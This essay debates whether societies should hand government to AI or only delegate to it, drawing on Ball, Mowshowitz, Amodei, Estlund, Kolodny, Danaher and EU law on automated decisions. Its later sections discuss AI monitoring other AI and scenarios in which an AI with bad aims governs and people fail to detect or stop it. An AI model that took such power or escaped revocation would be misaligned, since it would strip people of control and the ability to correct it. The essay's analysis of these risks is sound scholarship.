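Suppose people cause 12 deaths for every billion miles they drive, and self-driving cars cause three. A country that drives 3,000 billion miles a year would save 27,000 lives a year by switching entirely to self-driving cars. Someone who insists on driving puts other people at risk as well as themselves, so the country might reasonably ban human drivers from most roads.

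A legislature would have to pass that ban, however, and it could repeal it the following year. The cars' safety record would be an excellent reason for the law, but it wouldn't give the cars, or the company that made them, any right to keep people from driving. Passengers would also still choose where to go. Nearly everyone agrees that a car should reach its destination without killing anyone, and a crash is obvious as soon as it happens. A government has to choose the destination as well, and people disagree about that. (Even Hanson's futarchy would let elected representatives set the goal.)

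The driving argument therefore supports letting AI do many particular jobs once its record is good enough. It would support handing government over to AI only if AI were better at deciding what a society should aim for, and if people should give up the power to change their minds.

### The case against

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked the idea in an October 2026 Harvard lecture, which he adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He was speaking for himself, not OpenAI. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which machines run companies and governments. He said people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

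Ball thinks they have overestimated how quickly AI will displace people. He argued that if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. That is a fair point about forecasts, but it doesn't show that people will keep control in the end, or that they should. Ball accepted that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outperform those run by people, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go.

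Teslo's objection would hold even if every forecast came true. She asks what part most of humanity's consent would play in a handover, and what democracy would mean in a society whose people no longer decided its direction. She also doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Her essay opens with someone at a large AI company who told her that he did not prefer permanent disempowerment but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Parekh reports her estimate that 30% to 40% of people in AI safety outside the companies hold some version of this view. The figure is very rough, because Teslo had been in San Francisco for only three weeks and isn't describing a survey.

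Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, replies that opponents of handover have no workable alternative. Apart from not building superintelligent AI at all, every other plan he has seen seems to him either worse or too unstable to last. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak would use AI to monitor other AI so that people could stay in charge. Mowshowitz notes that even this plan would need a cap on how fast AI improves, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

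Competition is one reason to take this seriously. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI make every decision and grows by 20% a year, while the other waits for people to approve each decision and grows by 15%. After 20 years, the first will be about 2.3 times as large as the second. The second may give up human approval long before then, even if everyone who works there would rather keep it. The same could happen to countries.

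If Mowshowitz is right, people who oppose handover should also oppose building superintelligence. That would be an uncomfortable conclusion for executives whose companies are trying to build it. But his argument is about what will happen, not who is entitled to rule. A country that can't defeat an invader may have to obey him, but that doesn't give him a right to its obedience, just as Wolff's robber has no right to the wallet.

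### Governing and doing tasks

Much of the public dispute has been about Anthropic. Besides describing its employees' views, Mills collected remarks by its chief executive, Amodei. In February 2026, Amodei said people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to their judgement of what to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

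Amodei denied that he favoured handover. According to Castro, Amodei compared government by AI to autocracy, saying that more efficient decision-making wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. He said Mills's report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rival executives of talking about human control while selling products that automate just as much. Axios, which published the report, stood by it.

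Not everyone accepted the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects more broadly that a truly democratic approach to AI is incompatible with building machines to replace people, since nobody voted for that. Mowshowitz, however, finds the denial consistent with everything he knows Amodei has said in public.

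The remarks Mills quotes could come from someone who favours delegating a great deal but opposes handover. They aren't enough to establish what Anthropic's employees believe, or what the company would do if its AI became much more capable than people.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but a broad enough task turns into governing. Suppose a country gives an AI the task of reducing early deaths. Designing a cancer drug would help, but so would lowering speed limits, taxing sugar and closing pubs. If the AI can do all of these things without asking, it is governing as well as completing a task. The test is whether the people affected chose the aim, can refuse particular measures and can stop the whole project. An AI that handled every anaesthetic in the country could pass, but it would be much harder for one that divided up the national income to do so.

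### Rule by the knowledgeable

Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies to machines as well as people, and so does Darwall's objection to the financial expert. But some philosophers ask in return what makes an ignorant majority the boss.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors convicted a man without considering the evidence, they would wrong him, and nobody should enforce their verdict. Voters' decisions can also take away other people's money, freedom or lives. Brennan argues that citizens therefore have a right to competent government, and that epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, may be better than democracy. John Stuart Mill's milder proposal, in 1861, was to give educated people extra votes.

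The jury example gives a good reason to worry about incompetent decisions, but it doesn't show who should make them instead. If a court throws out a jury's verdict, the defendant gets a new trial under rules that applied before anyone knew who would be on the jury. A spectator doesn't gain the right to pass sentence by being the best-informed person in the room. Similarly, if voters kept choosing disastrous policies, that could justify better information, stronger courts or an AI that checks what each law would do, but it would take a further argument to show that the AI should take over.

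Estlund's own argument against epistocracy is that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He thinks reasonable people will always disagree about who is wise enough to rule. He also points out that educated people might share a bias, perhaps one nobody has identified yet, that does more harm than their education does good. AI models could also share such a bias, because a few companies train them in similar ways on similar data.

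Accuracy does matter to Estlund, who thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a random procedure would. An AI could meet his requirement on some questions. It would be unreasonable to reject a theorem that Lean has checked, and it may become unreasonable to reject an AI's forecast of next winter's demand for gas. But reasonable people will still disagree about how many cold homes a country should accept to burn less gas. An AI might have a better answer here too, but few people could tell, since they would have to judge its answer by the moral views they already hold.

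### Being ruled by a superior

The philosopher Niko Kolodny explains why someone might object even to a ruler who is always right. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people have a claim not to be set below another person in a hierarchy. A servant whose master always treats her kindly and chooses well for her is still his inferior. A citizen of a democracy has to obey laws she may dislike, but she isn't obeying a superior, because everyone has an equal opportunity to influence those laws.

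Kolodny's claim is about inferiority to other people, so it may not apply to an AI if depending on one is more like depending on the weather than obeying a master. A farmer whose crops depend on the rain isn't the rain's inferior. Government by AI might also remove some hierarchies. Athmeya Jayaram and Jacob Sparks argued in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that replacing officials' discretion with automated systems can make people freer and more equal. A woman applying for housing benefit, for instance, would no longer have to please a clerk who could lose her form.

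But if a company can change an AI's aims, the people who run the company have power over everyone the AI governs, and Kolodny's objection applies to them. If nobody can change its aims, no person ranks above anyone else, but nobody can correct its mistakes either. The solution is for everyone to share the power to change the AI as equals, so that they delegate power to it rather than give it up.

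The objection also gets stronger as AI becomes more like a person. Someone who recommends AI as a ruler because it is wise and good treats it as a superior rather than an impersonal force like the weather. Mills quotes Elon Musk's prediction that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors". A Labrador may be healthy and very happy, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies.

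Kolodny thinks unequal power is less objectionable if people can easily leave, if it covers only limited matters, or if the people under it control it as equals at some higher level. A worker, for example, can resign, and her boss can't tell her whom to marry. But under handover, people would have nowhere else to go, the AI's power would cover society as a whole, and people couldn't overrule it at any higher level.

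Bentham's Bulldog suggests giving digital minds political rights, which might escape the objection. There could be so many of them that they would eventually make nearly all decisions. In a country with 100 million people and 100 billion digital minds, people would cast about 0.1% of the votes, but each person's vote would count as much as any other. If digital minds can suffer, they may well deserve some political protection. But a program can be copied, so whoever controlled enough computers could quickly create a majority. The copies might also think alike, and counting each one's vote would then be like counting the guru's followers as independent witnesses. The scheme would need a rule about copying before the first election.

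The blogger also proposes letting people keep the solar system while AI decides what happens in the rest of the universe. People would then keep the right to decide about nearly everything they now care about. They would hand over much less than Teslo fears, though they would have to trust the AI to keep to the agreement.

### Decisions that citizens can't follow

AI could come to govern without anyone deciding that it should. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher used "algocracy" for government in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in decisions. In an argument modelled on Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, he claimed that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens the legitimacy of public decisions even when it improves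 their results.

Suppose a city uses an AI to choose which families its social workers visit. The mayor is still in office and the council still votes on the budget, but neither can tell a father why a social worker has come to his door, because neither knows. The council could stop using the system, which Danaher calls resistance. But if the system finds more children in danger than the social workers did, stopping would leave some of those children unprotected. The alternative is accommodation, such as having people review the system's choices or helping citizens understand them. Danaher thought neither approach was likely to succeed unless people gave up other things they value.

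His worry about understanding may have become less serious since 2016, because a language model can answer the father's questions in plain words. Those answers would help only if they accurately described how the system chose his family, which isn't guaranteed. The worry about taking part doesn't depend on the quality of the explanation, because the father could receive a complete and accurate one and still have no way to change the rule.

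### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a limited right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, people can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

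Organisations could avoid the rule if a token human approval were enough. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman would in practice have had no right against either of them, since the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA had supposedly made no decision.

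In February 2025 the court added to this in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula isn't enough.

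Legislators, however, have been relaxing limits on automated decisions. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions automatically, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. This largely replaces a right not to face an automated decision with a right to challenge one afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the same decision.

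People who care only about accuracy might welcome these changes, since human reviewers often make a more accurate system's decisions worse. But a right to review also lets people put their case to someone who must answer it. A woman refused a loan can argue that the unpaid debt counted against her belongs to someone else with the same name. Even if she is wrong, she has had a hearing. But that hearing is worth little if the reviewer has two minutes for each case and always confirms the score.

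Article 22 also protects people only from decisions about them as individuals. It gives nobody a right to contest an AI's advice to a finance minister about income tax, although that advice might affect everyone in the country. People have to rely on elections to challenge decisions of that kind.

### Can people take power back?

A government could let AI set its taxes under a law that ended the AI's power after four years unless parliament renewed it. Legally, this would be delegation, however many decisions the AI made. But to keep control in practice, parliament would also have to notice when the AI was doing badly, have someone else who could do the job, and be able to make the AI stop.

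Voters already struggle to recognise bad decisions. Few can assess what a central bank does, but they can still vote out a government over high prices, because they feel the effects and opposition politicians have a reason to tell them what went wrong. If no person understood an AI's policies, voters would still feel the effects but couldn't tell whether another policy would have been better. Suppose an AI starts to govern badly just after an election, and voters have a 50% chance of recognising this at each election, held every four years. The bad government will last eight years on average if they remove the AI once they recognise the problem. If the chance falls to 5%, it will last 80 years on average.

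Other AI systems could act as the opposition. A rival system might find mistakes that no person would, and on some questions it could give people evidence they can check for themselves, such as a proof in Lean. But if both systems came from similar training, they might miss the same things, and if they disagreed about something nobody could check, voters would be like Goldman's novice, who has to decide which of two experts to believe. A country could also keep people running some services, similar to the control group that Froomkin and colleagues considered for diagnosis. Comparing the results would show roughly how much the AI was adding, and some people would keep the skill to take over, but those who used the worse service would be worse off.

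Whether people should keep the power to revoke an AI's authority depends on how likely the AI is to go wrong. Suppose permanent handover to an AI with good aims is worth 100, and revocable delegation to the same AI is worth 80, because people sometimes overrule it when they shouldn't. If its aims are bad, handover is worth nothing, but delegation is worth 60, because people find out and stop it. Handover is then better only if the chance of bad aims is below 25%.

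Now suppose people can no longer assess the AI's decisions. They still overrule it at times, so delegation to a good AI is still worth 80. But they no longer stop a bad one, so delegation to a bad AI is worth nothing, just like handover. Handover now looks at least as good as delegation, however likely the AI is to have bad aims. A society that let its judgement lapse would therefore find the argument for handover more convincing than before, even though the AI had become no more trustworthy.
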